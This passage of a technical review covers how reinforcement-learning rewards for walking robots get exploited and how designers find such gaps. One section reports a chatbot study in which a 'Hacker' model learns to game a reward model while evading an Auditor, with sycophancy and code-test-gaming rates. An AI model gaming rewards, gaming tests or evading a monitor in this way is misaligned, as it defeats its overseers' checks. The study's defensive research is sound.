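An older proposal is to keep the reward formula short and change the training environment. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, suspected that locomotion rewards are so sensitive partly because policies learn tricks that work only in one setting. On a flat floor, many odd gaits score about as well as a good one. Hurdles and gaps should eliminate the fragile gaits and widen the score differences among the rest.

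A two-dimensional walker, a four-legged body and a humanoid were trained in simulation, with a new obstacle course generated for every trial. The main reward was forward speed. The walker learned to jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms, although no term specifically rewarded jumping or crouching. These skills appeared consistently across random seeds.

The reward included more than forward speed. It penalised torque for all three bodies. The walker also lost reward if its torso left a set range of height and tilt, the other two lost reward for straying from the middle of the track, and the humanoid earned a bonus for every step without a fall. Heess and colleagues took these terms from earlier work and did not adjust them to produce particular skills. The study therefore shows that varied ground can teach new skills without new reward terms, but it does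 not show that the older terms were unnecessary.

Training on varied terrain cannot remove a habit that loses no reward on any terrain. Bora's humanoid trained on generated terrain and still kept its waist at its limit. Escontrela and colleagues cite the 2017 study when they say that learned controllers are often too jerky and unnatural for real robots.

Difficult ground can also make a search more likely to settle on a behaviour that is easier than walking. *Neural Approaches to Co-Optimization in Robotics* (2022) describes a search that adjusted both the body and the policy of a simulated four-legged "ant". On a slope, seven of eight runs ended with the ant standing still. The researchers believe that many of the early bodies could not move forward, so the policy learned to stand as the safer option. The search then moved towards large bodies that could balance with little energy, which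 made walking even harder.

During training, halving the reward for staying upright got all eight runs moving. The ants that walked scored far higher than the standing ones even under the original reward, so it ranked the two behaviours correctly. The search got stuck at a low score because the slope of the reward made it hard to leave.

Engineers still train on varied terrain, but they now combine it with constraints or many-term rewards. Kim and colleagues trained on five types of generated ground, including hills and stairs, and introduced harder versions as the policy improved. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz also made the terrain rougher during training, and used a reward with 19 terms.

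### Copying movement from animals and people

Escontrela and colleagues replaced the 13 hand-designed terms with a style reward based on examples. They took 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning in place, and converted it to fit the A1's body.

A second neural network, the discriminator, learns to tell the dog's movements from the robot's. Its input is a pair of successive moments. Training pushes its output D towards 1 for the dog and −1 for the robot, and the policy earns

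style reward = max(0, 1 − (D − 1)²/4).

The style reward is 1 when the discriminator classifies a movement as the dog's, 0.75 when its output is 0 (undecided), and 0 when it classifies the movement as the robot's with high confidence. The full reward weights style at 0.65 and following the commands at 0.35.

The resulting gait used about a quarter less energy per metre than the gait learned from the hand-designed terms. On the real robot, the policy steered round sharp turns and switched from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second.

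In simulation, though, the A1 ran 4 to 10 per cent slower than commanded. Escontrela and colleagues' velocity term has a pointed peak, so a flat one cannot be the reason. The policy may have traded some speed for a closer match to the dog's movements, which carries more weight in the reward, but they did not test this. Kim and colleagues object that a policy trained this way can produce only the kinds of motion in its examples. The restriction is not absolute, because the A1 followed speeds and turns that the recordings lacked.

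The discriminator is also a proxy, and the policy learns to produce movements that the discriminator misclassifies as the dog's. Because the discriminator keeps training on the robot's latest movements, any movement that is misclassified at first soon becomes a training example labelled as the robot's. But its input contains only positions and velocities, so a gait could match the dog's in both and still strain the motors or strike the ground too hard.

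Copying also fails if the robot cannot perform the example. Bora wrote a motion by hand for a humanoid standing on one leg, with its centre of mass 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot. Any robot that held this pose would fall. With a large penalty for falling, the best policy is to stay as close to the pose as possible while remaining upright, and Bora's robot did this by keeping both feet down. Seven changes to the reward, the starting state and the exploration failed to get it to stand on one leg.

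Bora fixed this by correcting the example motion. Each degree of lean in the supporting leg moves the centre of mass by 0.95 centimetres, so the pose needed about 22 degrees. Bora used 20, which left the centre of mass 2 centimetres short. The other foot then stayed off the ground throughout when the motion was played back without any learned correction. Recordings of real people or animals are less likely to have this fault, because a person or animal has already performed the movement, though with a different body.

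Recent humanoid work copies people on a larger scale and still relies on penalties. In *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control*, Allshire, Choi and colleagues (2025) turned 123 smartphone videos of people climbing stairs, sitting down and crossing uneven ground into training examples for the Unitree G1. They wanted as few hand-designed terms as possible, but they note that human motion does not quite fit a robot, so copying it exactly can require impossible movements.

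Their reward has 16 terms, compared with nine in Rudin and colleagues' reward. Eight of them reward matching the person's movement, including joint angles, body positions and foot contacts. The reward also penalises abrupt commands, reaching joint limits, collisions and feet that slide while touching the ground. Two of the penalties are specifically meant to discourage the exploitation of simulator physics.

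They also changed the simulator and the termination rule. When a body part overlaps the terrain, the simulator pushes it out, much as it did with Cheney's soft robots, and they capped the speed of this push at 0.1 metres per second. The termination rule ends a trial when the robot strays too far from the example. In the last stage of training they allowed four times the original error, because a strict rule would have ended trials before the robot could learn to recover from a stumble. The real G1 later slipped on a staircase, hopped briefly on one leg and carried on down.

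## How are gaps discovered once search is running?

Many of the repairs described so far, such as Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's penalty for calf contact, began with someone watching a robot move badly. Running the search and watching the highest-scoring results is still the basic way to learn what a reward leaves out. The score is a poor guide, because Krčah's flipping poles and the flying robot at Tsukuba both scored well, and the researchers understood them only after seeing them move.

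Designers can still use unusual numbers to decide when to watch a robot's behaviour. Lehman and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm that learned to reach its targets but took five times as long as in earlier experiments. When the researchers watched it, they found that a bug had disabled the arm's main motor. The arm was turning its elbow slowly away from the target and whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round. The researchers would have missed the bug if they had checked only whether the arm reached its target.

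Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tried to automate some of this watching. They ran six detectors on trials from 15 simulated tasks, four of which involved walking or running. Three experts labelled 2,156 of the trials. Of the labelled trials that the detectors flagged, 78.4 per cent were reward hacking, and the detectors caught 81.7 per cent of all the hacking in the labelled set. These figures cover all the tasks together, including video games and grid mazes.

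One detector flags scores far outside the usual range. If the middle half of all scores lies between 10 and 14, it flags anything above 26. It would catch a tenfold jump like Krčah's, but it would miss an exploit that scores only slightly better than walking. Two other detectors compare the reward with a separate measure of the true objective. For the walking bodies, that measure was energy efficiency. This comparison would probably expose the A1 that vibrated its feet, but it might miss a waist held at its limit, which may use little energy.

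Watching a policy can also fail to reveal a gap. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp objects using people's judgements of short video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the researchers had to add visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A walking policy is not usually rewarded for looking good on video, so training does not push it towards such tricks. But a designer who always films a robot from its left side may not notice that it drags its right leg.

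### Keeping the best gait of every kind

An ordinary search shows the designer only the behaviours that won. If walking on the knees scores slightly less than the winning gait, the search discards it, and it may reappear only after someone has repaired the reward against the winner. Quality-diversity search keeps the best behaviour it finds of each of many kinds. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe a simple version called MAP-Elites, which works as follows:

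1. The designer chooses a performance measure, such as speed, and a few features that describe a behaviour, such as how long each foot touches the ground.
2. The designer divides the range of each feature into steps. Every combination of steps is one cell in a grid.
3. The program generates some random policies, tests them and puts each one in the cell that matches its features. If two policies belong in the same cell, it keeps the one that performs better.
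4. The program picks an occupied cell at random, makes a randomly altered copy of its policy and tests the copy.
5. The copy goes into the cell that matches its own features, provided that the cell is empty or the copy outperforms the policy already there. The program then returns to step 4.

The search keeps a slow gait as long as it is the fastest of its kind, and an altered copy of it may be a fast gait of another kind. Mouret and Clune point out that if a cell stays empty, either no behaviour of that kind is possible or the search failed to find one.

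In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used MAP-Elites to build a collection of gaits for a six-legged robot. They scored each gait by how far the simulated robot moved in a set direction in five seconds. They sorted the gaits by the share of time each of the six feet spent on the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Each gait had 36 settings, and a copy usually differed from its parent in about two. After 40 million trials, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer, the program had filled about 13,000 cells.

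Most of this success came from building on earlier gaits. In a shorter comparison of 20 million trials, MAP-Elites filled 83 per cent of the cells with gaits that averaged 0.22 metres per second, while random sampling filled 55 per cent with gaits that averaged 0.06 metres per second.

The researchers assumed that one cell would have to stay empty because it required the robot to walk without any of its six feet touching the ground, but MAP-Elites filled it. According to Lehman and colleagues, the team was puzzled until they watched the video, in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The measurement skipped the first few tenths of a second, so foot contact before the flip did not count.

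The performance measure allowed this because it rewarded distance regardless of which parts of the body touched the ground. A search for speed alone would have revealed the gap only if elbow-walking had beaten every upright gait. The designers found it because they expected a particular cell to be empty. Other designers could do the same by listing, before the search starts, the cells that a sound reward should leave empty or low-scoring. Watching every gait is less practical, since 13,000 gaits at five seconds each take 18 hours.

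The value of the worst gait in the collection that scores at least c is also an upper bound on W(c), the value of the worst policy that scores at least c. W(c) may be much lower, because the search can miss gaits and each cell of the grid keeps only one.

The grid separates gaits only by the features it records. Two gaits with the same foot contacts compete for one cell, even if one of them twists the waist to its limit. Adding waist angle as a seventh feature with five steps would separate them, but would increase the number of cells to 78,125. Cully and colleagues had the same problem with a robot arm whose grid recorded only the gripper's final position. In two of 14 damage conditions, the arm reached its target in only 60 and 80 per cent of attempts, because the grid did not contain the movements it needed.

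When the six-legged robot used each of ten other sets of features, the gaits it found after losing a leg were at most 17 per cent slower. This suggests that the choice of features matters little for recovering from damage. It may matter more for finding exploits, because a designer needs a feature that separates the exploit from ordinary walking.

### A rule that ended trials before the gap appeared

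*Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Batra, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) combines this kind of search with PPO. PPO estimates which changes to a policy would make it faster and which would keep each foot on the ground for longer. The program mixes these changes in random proportions, tests the resulting policies and adds the successful ones to the grid. It then moves the search in the direction that improved the grid most and repeats the process.

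PPO needs a number at every step, but the share of time a foot spends on the ground is known only at the end of a trial. Batra and colleagues therefore give the algorithm a 1 whenever the foot touches the ground and a 0 otherwise, so that the average over the trial is that share. For a simulated humanoid, the grid had one such feature for each foot. One of its fast gaits was a jump with the left foot on the ground 30 per cent of the time and the right foot 22 per cent.

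Batra and colleagues told Dharna and colleagues that they had removed the usual rule that ends a trial when the torso is too low. They had expected the cell with no foot contact to be unreachable, but the humanoid fell over immediately and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air as if gliding. Each foot touched the ground for close to 0 per cent of the trial.

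A termination rule can hide a gap in the reward. Suppose that a humanoid earns one point per metre in a 20-second trial, and that it walks at 1.2 metres per second and glides at 1.5. Over the full trial, walking earns 24 points and gliding earns 30. But if the rule stops the trial half a second after the robot starts to fall, gliding, which begins with a fall, earns less than one point. The search then produces a robot that walks, and the designer may wrongly credit the reward instead of the rule.

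A reward's dependence on a termination rule does no harm until someone reuses the reward without that rule, perhaps to teach a robot to crawl under an obstacle or get up after a fall. A designer can look for such gaps by removing one termination rule at a time and running a separate search for each. If the robot does something unacceptable, the reward depends on the missing rule.

### Exploits that may also be useful

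Dharna and colleagues call the gliding humanoid an exploit and compare it with the elbow-walking robot. Lehman and colleagues list elbow-walking among "Unexpected, Yet Valid, Solutions". Both labels can be right, because whether a behaviour is an exploit depends on what the designer intended. Cully and colleagues wanted a wide range of gaits in case the robot was damaged, and walking on its elbows would be useful if all six feet were broken.

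They tested the collection on a real robot. After it was damaged, the robot tried the gait with the highest predicted speed, measured the actual speed and adjusted the predictions for similar gaits. It repeated this until a gait reached at least 90 per cent of the highest speed still predicted for any gait. The table compares the median speed of the chosen gaits with that of a standard tripod gait, in which three legs support the robot while the other three swing.

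| Condition of the robot | Tripod gait (m/s) | Chosen gait (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg half its length | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| One leg with a makeshift repair | 0.12 | 0.30 |

A robot with a damaged leg typically found a gait in about a minute and eight attempts. The search was this quick because of the collection. In simulations of a robot with one leg missing, a similar trial-and-error method that searched the 36 settings directly, without the collection, reached only 0.04 metres per second after 17 attempts, compared with 0.26 for the full method.

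These results show that having a variety of gaits is useful, but not that elbow-walking itself is. For example, when the robot lost a leg, the gaits that were still fast included those that had used it least. Elbow-walking might also have been awkward on the real robot, which measured its speed with a camera on top of its body.

That camera could have produced an exploit. When damage made the robot flip over, the software sometimes wrongly reported that it had moved several metres forwards or backwards. The trial-and-error method could then have chosen a gait that left the robot on its back, because that gait appeared to be very fast. Cully and colleagues prevented this by counting any distance below zero or above two metres as zero. Two metres in five seconds is 0.4 metres per second, about the speed of the best simulated gait, so the limit excluded few genuine results.

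### An average that hid a 59-degree error

Bora argues that the tests engineers use during and after training are also proxies, and can fail even if the reward is sound. Bora's examples come from the same simulated humanoid that crept forward and twisted its waist.

A curriculum makes training harder in stages, and a gate is the test that decides when to move on. Bora's robot was learning to lift one leg by copying an example motion, starting with a smaller version. The gate enlarged the motion whenever the error, averaged over ten joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees). The robot passed every check, even though the hip meant to lift the leg missed its target by 59 degrees and both feet stayed on the ground.

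If one of n joints misses by e radians for a fraction ρ of the motion, it adds

ρe/n

to the average. Here the hip missed by 1.03 radians for about 0.3 of the motion, so it added only 0.3 × 1.03/10 = 0.03 radians. The training log showed a total of 0.06 to 0.07. To fail the test on its own, the hip would have had to miss by 8.3 radians, which is more than a full turn. Adding a check for falls did not help, because a robot that keeps both feet down does not fall.

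Bora's correction uses the largest error at any moment among the joints that the motion moves, so a 59-degree error fails a 14-degree limit. The new gate also requires the lifted foot to reach a minimum height and to carry less than one newton for part of the swing, so the robot cannot pass without lifting the foot.

A gate can also be too strict. One of Bora's gates required the foot to be in the air for 50 per cent of the swing, but the half-size example motion reached only about 30 per cent when played back. Bora now recommends measuring what the example achieves at each stage and setting the requirement no higher than that.

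The faulty gate enlarged the motion seven times, each time almost as soon as the schedule allowed. Bora points out that a gate that never rejects a policy gives no information about skill, and recommends recording how often the gate rejects one. That record is easy to keep and would have raised suspicion here. Bora also claims that training optimises against a gate just as it does against a reward, because the gate selects the policies that pass. That seems doubtful in this case, because the gate rejected no policies and so could not have selected among them, and the averaging is enough to explain the error.

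Random noise in the policy's output produced another false success. During training, measured foot height reached 61 to 69 per cent of its target, but without the noise the policy did not lift the foot at all. The noise was tipping the foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's centre of mass while the foot still carried about 360 newtons, roughly half the robot's weight. Bora's remedy is to test the policy without noise and count height only when the foot carries almost no load.

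Even a fair test can mislead if its difficulty changes. The program had saved Bora's policy but not the curriculum's settings, so when Bora restarted training, the speed range dropped from 1.7 to 1.0 metres per second and the terrain became easier. Average scores from before and after the restart are therefore for different tasks. The program should save the settings with the policy, and comparisons should use a fixed set of tests.

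### Why a gentle push looked worse than a hard one

Bora also tested how well the humanoid kept its balance when pushed. The program started all the robots together and, after a fixed time, pushed them all at the same moment. A push of 0.5 metres per second from one side knocked over 88 per cent of them, but a push of 2.0 metres per second from the same side knocked over only 50 per cent.

The robots had started together with the same policy, so they were all at about the same point in their stride when the push came. Whether a robot falls depends on that point. Suppose a certain push topples a robot during one fifth of its stride and is harmless during the rest. The correct fall rate is 20 per cent, but a synchronised test will give either 0 or 100 per cent, however many robots it includes.

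Pushing each robot at its own random time corrects this. When Bora spread the pushes over one second, longer than a step cycle, the fall rate rose steadily with push strength.

| Strength of push | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell while walking | 3% | 27% | 35% | 47% |
| Fell while standing | 10% | 38% | 44% | 62% |

An apparent difference between pushes from the left and from the right also disappeared. A small bias can remain if the time window is not a whole number of cycles. For example, with a 0.8-second cycle and a one-second window, a quarter of the stride gets twice as many pushes as the rest.

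Another error came from combining the results for different directions. The program reported the strongest push that caused no falls in at least one direction, even though 38 per cent of the robots fell in another. It has to report the result for the worst direction to support a claim that the robot withstands a push from every side.

The errors in the push test came from the way Bora set it up, so they did not depend on search, and a better reward would not have removed them. They could, however, lead a designer to add a reward term for a weakness the robot does not have.

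### Training an attacker on purpose

A designer can also train one network to look for exploits and another to recognise them. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method for chatbots. A chatbot's reward usually comes from a reward model, a neural network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer.

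Beigi and colleagues freeze the reward model and train two opponents. The Hacker is a language model that tries to maximise

R + λ log A,

where R is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuinely good, and λ sets how much the Hacker gains by avoiding detection. A further penalty keeps it from producing gibberish. The Auditor is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activity.

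The Auditor learns what good answers look like from answers people preferred. Its examples of exploits are Hacker answers that score higher than the preferred answer but differ from the rejected one in another way, as measured in the reward model's internal activity. The program also stores exploits the Auditor missed, so that the Auditor can still detect old exploits as it learns new ones.

The trained Auditor then adjusts the reward for an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot receives R × A^γ, where R is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's score and γ is 2 or 3. In a test on high-scoring answers, the reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits. The Auditor's scores were 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, an answer the Auditor scores at 0.89 keeps 79 per cent of its reward, and one scored at 0.21 keeps 4 per cent.

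The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing visible code tests without solving the problem. Lower numbers are better.

| Problem | Before reward training | Ordinary reward training | Reward model retrained on Hacker's answers | With Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
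| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Gaming code tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The method would need several changes for a hand-written walking reward. A formula has no internal activity to read, so the Auditor would have to evaluate the movement from joint angles, contact forces and torques. These inputs would have to include quantities that the reward leaves out, because an Auditor given only the reward terms could not detect a twisted waist that no term measures.

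There are also no preferred and rejected answers to learn from, so the designer would have to supply examples of acceptable movement, perhaps by labelling videos or recording a trusted controller. A model trained on these examples would resemble the discriminator that Escontrela and colleagues trained on a dog's movements, and it might likewise give a good gait a low score because it was unfamiliar.

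Multiplying the reward by the Auditor's rating would cause a further problem, because walking rewards can be negative. If an exploit receives a reward of −1, multiplying it by a rating of 0.04 raises the reward to −0.04. The designer would have to subtract a penalty instead, or first add a constant that keeps the reward positive.

The attacker needs less change, since any search for a high score can turn up exploits. A more directed attacker could maximise an unwanted quantity, such as torque or waist angle, while keeping the reward above c. This would approximate the worst-case test W(c) for one kind of fault, though someone would still have to choose the quantity. The constrained training of Kim and colleagues could in principle run this search, with the reward as the constraint.

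The adversary's reward can also be faulty. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated control task in which an adversary changed a joint's resistance while two agents learned to move. The adversary received a higher reward when one agent outperformed the other, which was meant to lead it to difficult but manageable conditions. Instead, it appeared to tell the agents apart, making the task easier for one and applying stronger forces to the other. Training failed, and the researchers did not fully establish how the adversary distinguished the agents.

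A designer of walking robots may get much of the benefit without the Auditor. In the chatbot results, retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers achieved between 64 and 85 per cent of the full method's improvement over ordinary training. For a walking reward, the designer would do the equivalent by letting an attacker collect bad gaits and then adding terms or limits to rule them out, as engineers already do with bad gaits found by chance.

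## What can be checked before training starts?

Some faults in a reward can be found before any policy exists, because a designer can apply the reward formula to any movement, including one only described on paper. This takes much less computation than an adversarial search for bad gaits, which has to run the simulator many thousands of times.

### Scoring movements by hand

The designer lists a few movements, such as walking well, standing still, shuffling and falling over immediately. The designer then estimates every reward term for each movement, adds the terms up over a whole trial and checks whether the totals rank the movements correctly. Instead of estimating the terms, the designer can run the reward code on recorded joint angles and speeds, since it accepts them from any source.

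Standing still is a good movement to start with. Suppose the command is 0.5 metres per second. Under the usual bell-shaped velocity term with s = 0.5, perfect walking earns 1 point a step and standing still earns exp(−1) = 0.37. Standing therefore wins once walking costs over 0.63 points a step more than standing in effort penalties. The margin depends heavily on the command:

| Command (m/s) | Standing still earns | Extra effort cost at which standing wins |
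|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Slow walking usually takes less effort than fast walking, but at 0.1 metres per second even a light effort penalty may make standing still score higher than walking. Because the policy receives the commanded speed as an input, it could learn to walk at high commanded speeds and stand still at low ones. A designer who checks only the top speed would miss this.

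Falling over can also score best. Suppose the penalties in a draft reward are so heavy that every step nets −0.1 points. A robot that falls at step 20 and ends the trial totals −2, while one that stays up for all 1,000 steps totals −100. Without discounting, the designer would have to deduct more than 98 points for the fall to make staying up score higher. With the usual discount of 0.99 per step, the future losses that a fall avoids total at most 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 points, so a deduction of 10 is enough. A survival bonus of more than 0.1 points per step also works, but it doesn't discourage standing still, because a standing robot collects the bonus too.

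Khandelwal and Gupta (2026), in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, report a run that fits this pattern. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with heavy penalties on body height, tilt and contact forces. Every trial ended with the body hitting the ground, and the average reward was −0.85. They did not test whether the policy was falling to escape the penalties, and it may never have learned to stay up. Later runs succeeded with equally heavy height and tilt penalties but a much smaller contact penalty and stronger rewards for following commands. Adding up the rewards and penalties for each movement might have revealed the problem, which was not visible from the individual weights.

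If the reward asks the robot to copy an example motion, the designer can check the example too, and Bora recommends doing so before designing any reward around it. Whenever the robot is meant to stand on one foot, its centre of mass must lie above that foot, which a program can check from the robot's geometry and masses. This test would have ruled out Bora's one-legged pose before the seven failed attempts to train it. A motion that passes can still fail, since a moving body can also topple through its own momentum. Bora therefore plays the example in the simulator without a learned policy, which takes one trial.

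### Eight checks from research on self-driving cars

The most systematic list of checks comes from research on autonomous driving. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on training simulated cars by reinforcement learning. They studied ten of these closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing details. Their eight checks are below, each with an example from walking.

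| Check | What to look for | Example from walking |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of acting instead of its result | A bonus for time with a foot in the air |
| Order of preference | A pair of outcomes that the reward puts in the wrong order | Falling halfway scores above standing still |
| Risk tolerance | The failure rate at which acting and doing nothing score the same | Seven falls in ten trials still beat standing |
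| Learnable loopholes | An unwanted habit that the reward encourages | Creeping forward when told to stand |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that no term measures | The angle of the waist |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Separate penalties for torque and energy use |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights tuned until one algorithm behaves well | Months of retuning on one robot |
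| Incomplete description | No stated termination rule, discount or time step | A fall deduction published without the discount |

Failing any of the first four checks means the reward has a fault, while failing any of the other four is a warning. The loophole check normally needs a trained policy, but Knox and colleagues suggest a version that uses a single recording. The designer edits the recording just enough to remove the bad habit, then scores both versions. For Bora's humanoid, this would mean changing only the waist angle, which would be reset to zero. If both versions scored the same, that would show that the reward does not discourage the twist, though the edited movement might not be physically possible.

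A designer can look for missing attributes by listing every motor and the reward terms that depend on it. The waist would have had no terms listed. Bora's rule is that each joint the policy controls needs either a penalty for leaving its normal position or a commanded target.

Knox and colleagues found faults in most of the published rewards. At least 13 of the 19 publications used shaping, such as points for staying near the centre of the lane. Of the eight shaped rewards they studied closely, none kept the shaping separate from the true reward. All eight research groups that described their design process tuned the reward by trial and error. Only one of the ten closely studied publications fully stated its reward, discount, termination rules and time step. These details can matter a lot, as the fall deduction of 98 or 10 points shows.

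Almost every modern walking reward would fail the shaping check if a designer applied it strictly. Knox and colleagues follow the textbook rule that a reward should measure outcomes and leave the method to the search. Low torque is arguably an outcome, because it spares the motors, but time with a foot in the air is a means to a good gait. Posture and symmetry are harder to classify, because a designer who wants a natural gait cares about how the robot moves as well as where it goes.

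### How many falls is a walk worth?

Knox and colleagues checked whether driving rewards score a car that crashes halfway to its destination higher than one that stays parked. Of the nine rewards with enough detail for the calculation, seven scored the crash higher.

They then asked how often a car could crash before the reward favoured staying parked. Let G be the total for a trip, and let p be the share of trips that succeed. Driving and staying parked score equally when

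G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Solving for p gives the success rate that the reward requires. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. A car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver would have met the strictest requirement. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

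The same calculation applies to walking, with standing still as the safe option. Suppose the command is again 0.5 metres per second, and walking loses 0.2 points a step more than standing. Over 1,000 steps, without discounting, walking earns 800 points and standing earns 368. A robot that falls after 500 steps of walking earns 400 points, minus any penalty for the fall.

| Deduction for a fall | Total for falling halfway | Share of trials that can end in a fall before standing wins |
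|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 100% |
| 200 | 200 | 72% |
| 1,000 | −600 | 31% |
| 10,000 | −9,600 | 4% |
| 43,000 | −42,600 | 1% |

If the reward deducts nothing for falling, a robot that always falls halfway through still scores higher than one that stands still. Whether a 72 per cent fall rate is too high depends on how much damage falls do. It may be acceptable in a simulator, where falls do no damage and a robot that stands still when told to walk is useless. On expensive hardware, even one fall in a hundred may be too many.

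A deduction of 43,000 would make training difficult. An untrained policy falls constantly, so it might learn that only standing is safe and never try to walk. Knox and colleagues discuss this objection for cars. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small deduction and raising it as the policy improves, so that it reaches its true value by the end of training.

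### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Scoring by hand covers only the movements a designer lists. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduces Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which compares two reward functions over a large sample of transitions and gives the difference as a single number. Each transition consists of a state, an action and the next state. The only other input is the discount factor.

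EPIC has to ignore differences that cannot affect which policy is best, such as potential-based shaping. It therefore first replaces each reward R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random and E is the average over those draws. A potential that raises the value of state s lowers the reward for every step out of s. It lowers the average R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels it.

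EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards across the sample. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The EPIC distance between two rewards is 0 when they differ only in shaping and scale, 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 1 when they are exact opposites. For the one-legged Hopper, Gleave and colleagues found a distance of about 0.71 between rewards for running and rewards for backflips. In their sample of random movements, a high score on one therefore gave almost no information about the score on the other.

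A quick version of the method made 25 reward comparisons in 17 seconds for a simple task in which a point moves along a line. Gleave and colleagues estimate that comparing the same rewards by training policies would have taken over four hours.

They also prove that a small distance limits the harm from training on the wrong reward. The loss in true reward is at most

16K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward per step. K is at least 1 and grows when the sample covers the trained policies' behaviour poorly. Even with K at 1 and a discount of 0.99, the limit is 1,600D times the typical reward. A policy that earns the typical reward at every step collects only 100 times that amount, so the guarantee means little unless the distance is well below 0.06.

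The choice of sample can change the answer completely. In one test, a point had to move around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matched the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it was higher than at the goal. They compared it with a reward that a neural network had learned from examples.

| Reward | Distance, random movement | Distance, expert movement | Distance, mixture of both | True reward after training |
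|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from examples | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looked closer to the true reward than the learned reward did when the comparison used only random or only expert movement. Only the mixture of the two included enough visits to the distant spot to reveal the difference. A walking robot that takes random actions mostly falls, so the designer would need to add recordings of many gaits, including bad ones.

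*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC tests learned rewards on transitions unlike those in their training data, where the rewards are inaccurate. This should matter less for a hand-written formula, which is not fitted to data. *STARC* (2023) places EPIC within a general framework for reward distances. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that an exact calculation needs every possible transition, so it is feasible only in small environments. Gleave and colleagues used samples for larger ones.

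The bigger obstacle for most designers is the lack of a true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that one is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest grouping rewards from different methods or data by similarity and trusting the larger groups more. Agreement among several drafts by one engineer is weak evidence, since the drafts may all leave out a term for the same joint.

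Comparing drafts can still show whether a change matters. Suppose an engineer adds a torque penalty that varies a tenth as much as the tracking reward and is unrelated to it. Ignoring the shaping correction, the old and new drafts have a correlation of 0.995 and a distance of 0.05. If the penalty varies as much as the tracking reward, the distance is 0.38. The distance measures how much the draft changed, and the engineer still has to judge whether it improved.

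### Finding ground on which plausible rewards disagree

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from the checks of Knox and colleagues. It argues that nobody can work out by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour in a setting as complex as traffic, and recommends generating critical situations automatically as a first step.

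He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, had already built a tool that proposes such situations. They start from the idea that a designer's weights are only evidence of what the designer wants. Weights that work on a flat floor could come from someone who cares a little about saving effort or from someone who cares a lot. The tool works as follows:

1. The designer writes weights that produce good behaviour in the situations tested so far.
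2. The program draws up a sample of other weightings that the designer might really have in mind. It considers a weighting w more plausible if the behaviour produced by the designer's weights also scores well under w. The probability is proportional to exp(βR), where R is that score and β is how careful the designer is assumed to be.
3. The program picks some new situations at random and works out the best behaviour for each plausible weighting in each situation.
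4. It shows the designer the situation that should do most to narrow down the weightings. The designer revises the weights, and the process repeats.

For example, suppose a walking robot is commanded to move at one metre per second, so perfect tracking earns 1 point and standing still earns 0.02. Walking takes one unit of effort on flat ground and two on a steep slope. The designer might want to subtract 0.2 or 0.6 points per unit of effort.

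| Ground | Walking, effort at 0.2 | Walking, effort at 0.6 | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Steep slope | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.02 |

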